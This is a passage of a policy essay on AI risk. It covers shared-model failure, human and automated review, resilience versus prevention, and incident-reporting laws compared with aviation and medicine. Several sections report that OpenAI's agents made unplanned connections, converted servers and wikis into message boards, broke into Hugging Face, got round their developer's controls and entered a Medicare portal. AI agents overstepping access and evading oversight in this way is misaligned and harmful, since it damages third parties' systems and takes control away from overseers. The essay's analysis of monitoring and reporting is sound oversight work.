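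Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which rejects the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. They point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants go without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. They also argue that an organisation could combine many algorithms into one, though they doubt that this is always practical. In their simulations, the combined algorithm performed about as well as the separate ones or better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss of overall welfare in a model of the job market and also finds no grave risk.

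These reassurances do not apply to hospitals. When one applicant loses a job to another, the number of jobs stays the same, but a failure at one hospital does not prevent a failure at another. A combined algorithm that everyone adopts is also a single system, so any error left in it reaches all its users.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that faults may be easier to find and fix in one system than in many, and this point does apply here. Suppose the ten hospitals pooled their money and cut a shared model's failure rate from 2 percent of days to 0.1 percent. All ten would then fail together on one day in a thousand, half the rate of large failures in the third row of the table, and small failures would disappear. A well-tested shared model can thus be better than imperfect variety. But it is hard to confirm that the rate is 0.1 percent, because testing is most likely to miss failures that rare.

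### Is speed worth giving up?

Organisations often adopt AI because it is fast, so adding a delay can remove the reason for having it. Maas describes this as a tension between automating a process for speed and loosening it so that people can respond to errors. Software may also remove slack that people would have kept. Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA* gives the example of an AI system that allocates resources in a supply chain solely to maximise output. It would keep no reserve stocks, and the chain would falter under stress, as many did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

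Most processes, however, do not need speed at every step. The housing office's agents can sort bills and draft payments immediately, and wait only before they send money. Delaying only the irreversible steps preserves much of the benefit. This does not help when the irreversible step is urgent, as when an air defence system has seconds to fire at a missile.

A regulator can remove the competitive disadvantage of a delay by imposing the delay on all competitors. For example, a trading firm that paused alone during a crash would lose money to firms that kept trading, but a market-wide halt stops them all together.

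Compliance with delays also declines over time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which daily practice gradually departs from written procedure as people look for quicker ways to work. A company that relies on a mandatory wait therefore has to check periodically that its staff still observe it.

### New parts and hidden connections

Perrow objected to redundancy because a safeguard is a new part that can itself fail. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and confused the operators further. Williams and Yampolskiy conclude from this that an AI system is easier to repair if it reports only that something has gone wrong than if it gives a misleading explanation.

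This objection is strong against adding monitors, backup models or other components, but weak against removing something. If the housing office withdraws an agent's access to the bank, the system has one fewer connection and nothing new to maintain. Removing unnecessary access should therefore come before adding equipment to supervise it.

Using different products may also provide less variety than it appears to, because products with different names may run on the same model or cloud provider. A defect in a foundation model can spread to everything built on it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. Buyers can ask suppliers what their products depend on and can also compare the products' errors directly. Kim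 and colleagues suggest that leaderboard operators publish such comparisons, since they already have the data.

AI agents complicate this because they can create connections that no designer planned, as OpenAI's did when they turned a package server into a message board. A diagram of approved connections is therefore a poor guide to how such a system is actually connected. Designers can block every connection by default and treat any unexpected one as a reason to halt the system, but this works only against routes they have thought to block or monitor. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing agents by their whole configuration, including instructions, memory and tools. Two agents built on different models are hardly independent if both follow the same corrupted memory file.

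### When the person merely approves

A human checkpoint is the most familiar form of decoupling and perhaps the easiest to get wrong. A person who approves requests out of habit delays them without judging them, a problem Maas warned about with the Patriot missile batteries in mind.

Workload can have the same effect in an office. If the housing office's clerk has two hours to approve 400 payments, she has 18 seconds for each. After weeks in which nearly all the payments were correct, she has little reason to spend even that long. She may also see only the agent's summary, which lists the second payment as a legitimate retry.

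Kolt and colleagues doubt that manual oversight can keep up with AI systems used on a large scale, and think automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. But an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the system it reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Replacing a human reviewer with a second model can reduce lapses of attention but introduce common-mode failure, where both models make the same mistake.

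An office can get better review from the clerk by asking her to make fewer decisions. She could review only payments that are large, unusual or impossible to reverse, using the bank's own records instead of the agent's summary. Her manager could occasionally slip in a fake payment to see whether she stops it. She also needs the authority and time to refuse, because she will learn to approve payments if every refusal makes the office miss a deadline.

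## Should policy favour resilience over prevention?

Decoupling changes an AI system and its connections. Resilience concerns the society around the system: its capacity to withstand harm, limit it and recover, whatever the cause. Prevention aims to stop a harmful event from happening at all, for instance by testing models before release or limiting who can use them. Arguments for putting resilience first tend to run together three claims:

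- Prevention will sometimes fail, so society should prepare for failure.
- The next dollar does more good if governments spend it on resilience.
- Preventive restrictions do harm of their own, so governments should avoid them.

Normal accident theory supports only the advice to prepare. If some accidents will happen however hard people try, it makes sense to have backups and ambulances ready. But the theory does not estimate how much preparation achieves compared with prevention. Perrow himself wanted nuclear plants closed, the most complete form of prevention available, and one of his reasons was inept disaster response.

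### What the next dollar buys

Whether resilience is the better investment depends on the hazard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe epidemic kills 100,000 people, and that nature and laboratory leaks have a 2 percent chance of causing one each year. Attackers who use AI add either 1 or 4 percentage points to that risk. Limits on AI models would halve the attackers' contribution, while faster vaccines would save a quarter of the victims of any epidemic. If attackers add 1 point, vaccines would save more lives in an average year than limits would (750 compared with 500), but if they add 4, limits would save more (2,000 compared with 1,500).

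| Expected deaths per year | AI adds 1 point | AI adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither programme** | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| **Limits on AI models** | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| **Faster vaccines** | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| **Both** | 1,875 | 3,000 |

Vaccines also work against epidemics unrelated to AI. This advantage makes them the better choice under the assumptions in the first column but not under those in the second, and nobody knows which assumptions are closer to the truth.

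Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject calculations like this one because there is no useful record of events similar to AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. They prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This rule is sensible, and faster vaccines satisfy it, but it gives a reason to fund resilience without showing that the money should come out of prevention.

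### One chokepoint or many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a policy they call nonproliferation. It includes licences to build or distribute powerful AI, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

One argument for resilience is that safeguards inside a model cannot be the main defence against misuse, because harm depends on context. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. The danger lies in the attacker's plan, which involves many steps that look harmless. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the message whether a person or a model wrote it.

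They also doubt that governments could keep powerful models scarce. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. It would also depend on a single barrier. If someone stole a model's parameters or found a much cheaper way to train one, that barrier could fail, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences.

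In a 2026 follow-up, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe how to spread the defences across society:

| Hazard | Measures |
|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | Rewards for reporting flaws in software, well beyond the products of technology companies; AI-assisted test attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses; better patching |
| **Biological attacks** | Better screening of orders for synthetic biology; AI tools that rate the danger of new compounds; tracking of dangerous materials; trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps |

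Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software security. Anyone can download a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until it fails, and for years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person can match. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

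This precedent is encouraging for a software company with a security team, but less so for a school with nobody to install a patch. Unlike a fuzzer, an AI agent can also use the flaws it finds to carry out an attack.

The measures in the table also show that "resilience", as Narayanan and Kapoor use the word, includes a good deal of prevention. A company that screens DNA orders is trying to stop an attack. In the 2025 essay, the shock that society has to absorb may be the spread of a dangerous capability, for example through the release of an open-weight model. Resilience then means making harm less likely as well as less severe. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to put the barriers at the AI company or at the DNA suppliers, email providers and hospitals that an attacker has to get past later.

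Some of the policies also depend on a forecast about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor sort them into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical expertise in government.
- Defences that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
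- Measures that help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as open models and competition.

They recommend the last group "cautiously" and want policymakers to be ready to change course. A government that accepts the case for resilience can adopt the other three groups without deciding whether to encourage open models.

### When is an intervention extraordinary?

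The 2026 follow-up replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI may justify "extraordinary" regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. An intervention that meets more of these criteria needs a stronger justification.

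They do not condemn every restriction. They rank voluntary tests before release low on their scale and consider export controls on chips a modest step. They worry most about a government that decides which models anyone may publish, because each new technology would give it a reason to extend that power.

Two American episodes illustrate the worry. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. The encryption case is strong evidence that a restriction can backfire. But encryption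 is mainly a defensive tool, so limiting it was bound to weaken the public's protection, and the balance may be different for an AI model that is good at attacking.

The three marks are a reasonable test of legitimacy, but they do not distinguish resilience from prevention. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders would have two of the three, because it would restrict people in anticipation of harm and burden companies that have attacked nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such screening, presumably because it costs much less than licensing every model. A light enough restriction on AI companies could be justified on the same grounds.

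Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But bystanders can reasonably reject a risk too. Nageswaran made this point about AI agents, and Perrow gave bystanders particular weight because they have so little say.

### How much time do limits on access buy?

If a company withholds a dangerous model, attackers can wait for an open-weight model that matches it. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in May 2026, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. They used an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

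The lag may be longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting of the open models may have inflated that estimate. If that correction applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months. None of these figures measures the ability to break into a hospital's network or design a pathogen.

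Four to eight months is enough time for some kinds of work. A rough division might be:

| | Feasible in a few months | Likely to take longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Using the restricted model to find flaws in common programs, and writing patches | Installing the patches everywhere, and replacing machines that nobody can patch |
| **Biology** | Having experts test whether the model helps people evade order screening | Making screening compulsory, and building the capacity to produce vaccines |
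| **Government** | Warning hospitals and power companies | Passing laws, finding money and hiring staff |

Defenders who get early access to a new model can see its new abilities a few months before they become widely available. They get this lead again with each new model, but the leads do not add up to a longer one. A job that takes two years will still be unfinished when the abilities become widely available, unless someone started it before the model existed.

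Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if limits on access cause a delay of only a few months, resilience is the urgent priority. They also accept that such a delay could favour defenders by giving them time to prepare. In this respect, limiting access and building resilience complement each other, because a delay is most useful to a government that is already building resilience.

Limits could also lengthen the lag. Some developers may improve their models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a stronger model. To the extent that open-weight developers rely on this, withholding the strongest models would slow them down. The four-month figure comes from a period when most closed models were on sale, so the lag may be longer under strict limits.

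### Why governments put resilience off

Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to warn thousands of hospitals and schools and help them respond. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the US federal government is bad at this because decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened it. Restricting AI companies is easier, since the president can sometimes do it alone. It is also more morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even policies supported by both sides of the debate, such as transparency and auditing requirements, had produced no concrete federal action.

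This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for spending more on resilience, because a government that cannot coordinate its agencies may waste much of the money. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better policymaking would also help with every later technology. That is true, but policymaking may not improve soon enough for AI. In the meantime, the measures most likely to succeed are those that one body can carry out alone, such as a hospital group improving its own backups.

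### Preparedness and adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues made a related proposal in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They distinguish adaptation from measures that change what AI can do or who has it, such as blocking harmful prompts and regulating deployment. Adaptation takes AI's abilities and their spread as given and changes something else in society. They observe that it already gets most of the attention for modest AI systems but much less for advanced ones. They expect controlling AI's abilities to become less feasible as AI becomes cheaper to develop, so they want governments to put more effort into adaptation. They present it as a complement to controls on AI and don't claim that those controls do harm.

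In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness" for governments. He borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for events that have extreme effects, are hard to predict and seem easy to explain afterwards.

| Principle | What a government would do |
|---|---|
| **Anticipate large-scale harm** | Measure what leading models can do, require developers to audit their systems and report the findings, and protect whistleblowers |
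| **Diversify** | Set rules for chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers, and use several regulators |
| **Build for scale** | Pay for automated ways to audit AI, since human oversight of every system would cost too much |
| **Experiment** | Try out new rules and measure their effects |
| **Give weight to the worst cases** | Count catastrophic outcomes more heavily in cost-benefit analysis |

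His example of an experiment is a scheme that pays people to find flaws in high-risk AI systems. Officials would offer randomly chosen groups different rewards, compare the groups' findings with the results of ordinary incident reporting, and then hide flaws in some systems to see whether anyone noticed.

Kolt includes prevention at the source in preparedness. He would have governments require AI developers to install stronger safeguards, and he suggests that developers limit how people can use and copy the most advanced systems. He combines measures that should fail independently, so that one failure does not bring down the rest. The same reasoning favours using different models in different hospitals, and it is a reason to keep both prevention and resilience. Kolt also warned that policy concentrated on the use of AI and neglected research and development, where the 2026 break-ins occurred.

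Kolt and colleagues later applied complexity theory to the timing of intervention. They want regulators to have the resources to act early and on a large scale, to revise rules as evidence comes in, and sometimes to act on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. Kolt and colleagues compare early action to closing borders during an epidemic, which does little good once the disease has spread.

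Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm grows faster than the losses from acting early, precaution can pass a cost-benefit test that it might otherwise fail. Suppose a malicious program has infected 100 machines through AI agents, and the number doubles every day. If officials suspend the agents, the owners lose one day's work for each day of the suspension, so they lose ten times as much in ten days as in one. If officials instead wait ten days for firmer evidence, the number of infected machines grows to 102,400.

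Officials do not know on the first day which of many odd events will keep doubling. If they shut systems down each time, false alarms could do more harm than the shutdowns prevent. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely the AI system connects to others. That makes their argument strongest for infrastructure and widely used agents, and weak as a general reason to restrict AI.

### Harms that nobody can undo

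According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson argues for stronger intervention because AI systems develop abilities their developers did not expect. He agrees with them that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but he thinks that unknown and emergent risks set AI apart from earlier technologies, and that governments may need to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

The unpredictability matters because many defences are specific. A patch protects one program and a vaccine protects against one disease, so people cannot prepare either for a danger they have not thought of. Withholding a model protects against harm from all its abilities, including those nobody has found. But officials need a reason to withhold one model and not another, and tests also look mainly for dangers that people have imagined. Unknown risks are therefore an argument for slow, staged release more than for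 a ban on particular models.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post written in reply to the 2025 essay, argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without acting on its own, simply by making pathogens for biological weapons easier to design and produce. A single success could be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that defences at those stages work against attackers with or without AI. That is a good reason to strengthen those defences, but any additional attackers that AI enables would still pose a risk. The post concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about resilience could hold despite its criticism.

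The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield also denies that AI is normal technology, for a different reason. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments cannot regulate AI models without information about them, and that most information about the leading models is secret. Under her proposal, developers would register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested them and what risks they know of. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that a model was registered. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the model's registration, which would quickly stop lawful use.

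Registration without a safety standard is close to the transparency that Narayanan and Kapoor support. The power to suspend a registration is a chokepoint of the kind they distrust, though a fairly mild one, because the government would use it only after finding a reason. A criminal who has downloaded a model would ignore the suspension, so suspension would work better against faulty models used by honest people than against deliberate misuse.

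Resilience is hardest to defend when recovery is impossible. Kolt imagines attackers exploiting a flaw in AI systems that control aviation, causing a disaster on the scale of September 11 that starts a war. No compensation could make up for the losses, so he concludes that the only appropriate course is to try to prevent such a disaster. He also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that it is worth paying something to keep options open when a loss would be irreversible and its likelihood is uncertain.

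Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of resilience from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe a system that absorbs shocks while keeping essentially the same function and identity. By that standard, a country could lose 100,000 people in an epidemic and still be resilient, because its government and economy would continue. The definition suits a power grid, which engineers can restart. But recovery cannot undo deaths, which is a reason to prevent them, even if restricting AI models is only one of several ways to do so.

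### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised

In September 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had underplayed the risks of testing, the carelessness of AI companies and the unevenness of AI's abilities. Because they underplayed that unevenness, they said, they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field such as cybersecurity. They now consider it plausible, though uncertain, that AI agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they want urgent action.

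This revision weakens the argument against limits on access. In 2025 they wrote that better tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. They now think it might change, which makes it less certain that limits would do more harm than good, though it doesn't show that limits would be effective.

The break-ins also count against another part of the 2025 essay, because the harm in July 2026 happened during a trial. The essay argued that organisations try out an AI system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early and cause little harm.

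The attack on Hugging Face gives mixed evidence about the policies. Limits on public access would have done little, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out, which was a modest success for resilience. The company also needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack, which supports the argument that restrictions can deprive defenders of tools they need.

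Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that AI's dangers will become visible gradually. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. But they now ask for more prevention by developers than they did before, including better control of agents and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They still rely on defences elsewhere in society to counter deliberate misuse of AI.

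### An attack on a hospital group

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI agent to break into a group of hospitals, copy patients' records, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The table lists patching under resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, although a patch may prevent the attack.

| | Prevention at the AI developer | Resilience at the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** | Tests the model's ability to break into networks, trains it to refuse such requests, and gives defenders access first | Patch software, keep copies of records offline, practise working on paper, and agree where ambulances would go |
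| **During** | Detects the gang's activity and closes its account | Disconnect infected machines, switch to paper, and send emergency patients elsewhere |
| **After** | Blocks the method the gang used and reconsiders who should have access | Restore the records, fix the flaw, and warn other hospitals |

If the gang runs a downloaded open-weight model, the developer has no account to close and cannot change the gang's copy. The hospitals' measures work whether or not the model was downloaded. But stopping the attack is the only adequate protection against some harms, because the hospitals cannot make stolen records private again, and an emergency patient may die on the longer journey to another hospital.

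Timing may matter more than the choice between resilience and prevention. Suppose hospitals need a year to prepare for attacks by a gang that can strike as soon as it gets a capable model. If the developer sells the model to everyone on the day it is ready, and preparations begin that day, the hospitals are exposed for twelve months. Limiting access until an open-weight model catches up four months later reduces this to eight. If the hospitals instead start preparing eight months before the model is ready, they are exposed for four months without the limits and not at all with them.

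## Can incident reporting and investigation make AI safer?

Hospitals, power companies and AI developers can prepare for a failure sooner if they hear about smaller failures elsewhere. An incident regime, meaning the rules and bodies that require people to report, investigate and learn from AI incidents, exists to pass on that knowledge. Experience in aviation and medicine suggests that such regimes can work. But the first laws for frontier AI mostly require reports of grave harm, and they probably would not have required anyone to report the early signs of the attack on Hugging Face.

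### What a near miss can teach

Nobody can plan for an interaction that nobody has imagined, so the best way to learn about one is from an incident that does little harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on Perrow to argue that severe incidents with general-purpose AI are inevitable over time, and adds that audits before release may not prevent them all. The claim of inevitability goes further than Perrow's theory, but the case for reporting needs only the claim about audits, because any dangers they miss have to be found after release.

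The accident at Three Mile Island followed a near miss at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it still had not done so when the core at Three Mile Island melted, eighteen months after the near miss.

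According to normal accident theory, near misses are valuable but organisations are unlikely to learn from them. Davis-Besse illustrates both points. Much of the combination of failures behind the later accident had already occurred there, and the people best placed to understand it saw it but did not pass it on. Sagan found a similar failure in the nuclear weapons programme, where group interests blocked learning. Maas expects AI companies to have the same trouble, and worries that a near miss with AI may leave no recognisable sign.

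The events at OpenAI support only part of Maas's worry. The agents' message board was a warning sign in plain words, but the staff who saw it did not get others to act on it. Recognizing such a sign depends partly on having seen the pattern before. If developers and the UK AI Security Institute had exchanged reports of such message boards as they found them, an on-call engineer might have recognized this one. Maas suggests that AI might eventually learn to identify "signatures of failure" in other AI systems, but the examples it would need to learn from would have to come from reports.

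### How aviation does it

American aviation handles accidents and near misses through separate channels. After a crash, the airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately. The board sends investigators, who can demand records and testimony. Experts from the airline and the manufacturer help because they know the aircraft best, but lawyers and insurers may not take part. The board then publishes its view of the probable cause and recommends changes.

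The NTSB cannot impose those changes. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether to impose them, and it must answer a recommendation even if it rejects it. The two bodies are separate because the regulator's own rules or inspections may have contributed to the crash. People suing for damages cannot use the board's report on the cause as evidence, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

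Pilots can report near misses, such as straying from an assigned altitude, to the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Perrow praised. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. Staff remove the pilot's name, look for similar reports, and warn airlines or the FAA about hazards. According to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), reporting shields pilots from civil liability and gives them immunity from FAA penalties such as licence suspension. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

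The system grew out of a failure to share a warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident, but TWA's pilots did not hear of it.

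Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but airlines also acquired better engines, simulators and collision warnings over that period, so we can't credit reporting with the whole improvement. Gailmard and colleagues cite a NASA report which found that confidential reporting greatly improved aviation's safety culture, but its author, Linda Connell, directed the reporting programme, so it is hardly independent evidence. Individual cases like the Dulles crash provide a better argument for reporting, because we can identify which information would have helped and who lacked it.

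AI developers could copy aviation's reporting channels more easily than its incentives. Pilots report incidents partly because they would otherwise risk their licences, and partly because unsafe flights endanger them too. Engineers who test AI agents have no licence to lose and are seldom in danger from the agents. They are more likely to fear punishment by their employer, or a lawsuit against it. Immunity from a regulator would therefore do little to encourage them to report, but a confidential way to reach an outside body, with protection against dismissal, might help a good deal.

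### Lessons from medicine

Gailmard and colleagues base their proposal for AI largely on the reporting of "adverse events" in medicine. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety tests. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. Tests before sale were not enough, since a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000 will rarely appear in a trial of 3,000. From 1962, companies also had to report harmful reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

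Testing an AI model before release has the same limitation, and Gailmard and colleagues add others. A model's behaviour depends on where people use it, companies that adapt it can weaken its safeguards, and regulators know much less about it than its developer does. Incident reports would give regulators some of that knowledge without requiring the government to predict every danger.

Their design has two tiers, like the FDA's:

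| | Compulsory reports | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|
| **In medicine** | Manufacturers report serious reactions | Doctors and patients report whatever worries them |
| **Proposed for AI** | Leading developers report a short list of severe events | Users and companies that build on the models report lesser harms |

They compared 11 American reporting systems and reviewed 21 studies of how such systems perform. One of their main conclusions is that the list of incidents that must be reported should start short and specific. If the criteria are too broad, the agency receives thousands of trivial reports and overlooks the serious ones. The agency can add to the list later, as California has done several times with its data breach law, for instance to include fingerprints and other biometric data. They would also send reports to existing agencies, so that a report about a faulty AI medical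 device goes to the FDA and one about a cockpit problem goes to the aviation reporting system.

Medicine also shows why reports need to be investigated as well as collected. In 1998, academic researchers began RADAR, a project that investigates suspicious drug reactions case by case. It found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that neither trials nor ordinary reports had revealed, and found them faster than the FDA did alone. Several of these findings led to new warnings on drug labels. A government that only counted the reports it received about AI agents would miss most of their value.

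The number of incident reports can also mislead. Suppose users file 40 reports about an AI agent that carried out 2 million tasks, and 10 about another that carried out 100,000. The rates are 20 and 100 reports per million tasks, so the agent with fewer reports has a rate five times higher. Gailmard and colleagues accept that reports are little help in estimating the size of a risk unless developers also disclose how much people use each model. Even then, one agent may have a higher rate because its users are quicker to complain.

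Their advice to start with severe events fits poorly with the theory's emphasis on near misses, which by definition do no severe harm. Near misses would have to be reported through the voluntary tier, and Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting. A regulator could address this by requiring reports of a few precise events whether or not anyone is hurt, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated. That criterion is as narrow as "a person died", but much more likely to produce a report while there is still time to act. Aviation already has a similar rule requiring pilots and air traffic controllers to report near collisions in mid-air.

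### The laws for frontier developers

Three laws require frontier developers to report incidents. The table omits the EU AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
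| **Trigger** | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Similar to California's, after amendments |
| **Deadline** | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
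| **Who sees the report** | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymised summaries | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
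| **Status** | In force since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Gailmard and colleagues, writing in 2025, note that a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included incident reporting, but that Congress had not passed such a bill. That July, the White House told federal agencies in its AI Action Plan to build up their capacity to respond to AI incidents and recommended a centre for sharing information about threats, but it did not require developers to report anything. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, argued that this was not enough, telling Common Dreams in July 2026 that "we cannot rely on hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information."

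### Would they have caught the July attack?

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit neatly under any of the three laws. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below California's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The clause most likely to apply covers a model that deceives its developer. It applies only if the deception gets round the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to produce it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents certainly got round OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether they deceived anyone in the required sense and whether the episode showed enough added risk.

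The EU's Act has a different gap, because it generally exempts the testing of models before they go on the market. That exemption may cover the unreleased model behind most of the attack but not the public model behind the rest. It would be odd if the duty to report an attack depended on which model a small minority of the attackers used.

A reporting deadline would have changed little in this case. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, and Blumenthal (2026) dates its first public disclosure to July 21, which is sooner than any deadline in the table requires. The serious delay was the nine days OpenAI took to discover that its agents were responsible. Reports of earlier events, including the message board in May and the crash of the package server in early July, could have prevented the attack. But those events had hurt nobody outside OpenAI, and none of the three laws clearly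 required OpenAI to report them.

### Two delays

Slow discovery and slow disclosure need separate remedies. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The time OpenAI took to discover this is evidence about its monitoring, and the time it then took to tell the Australian government is evidence about its willingness to disclose. A 72-hour reporting rule can shorten only the second delay. Combining the two delays would make a company with poor monitoring look secretive, or let a secretive company blame its monitoring.

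A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives companies a reason not to look hard for incidents. A developer that reads its agents' transcripts every day will find more incidents, and have to file more reports, than one that reads them once a quarter. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, or by counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

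The Medicare case exposes another gap. The three laws require developers to report to officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, but none requires a developer to notify the owner of the system its agent entered, who can change passwords and warn patients. Europe's privacy regulation helps a little, since it gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach of personal data. But that duty rests mainly on the organisation that held the data, which may not know about the breach.

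Outsiders sometimes learn about an AI incident before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. In September, after a news report that its agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, OpenAI acknowledged that they had turned wiki sites into message boards and said such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). A vandalised wiki is unlikely to count as a serious incident under any of these laws, but together with the package server case it shows a pattern. This is a good argument for the voluntary tier in Gailmard and colleagues' design, because wiki editors could use it too.

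### An investigation by invitation

METR's inquiry into the July attack was the nearest thing to an NTSB investigation that AI has had. The table compares them.

| | NTSB after an airline crash | METR after the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | An act of Congress | An agreement with OpenAI |
| **Evidence** | Can compel records and testimony | Saw what OpenAI supplied, mostly transcripts from July 7 onward |
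| **Scope** | Equipment, crew, management and the regulator | The agents' behaviour from June 26 to July 13 |
| **Publication** | The board decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

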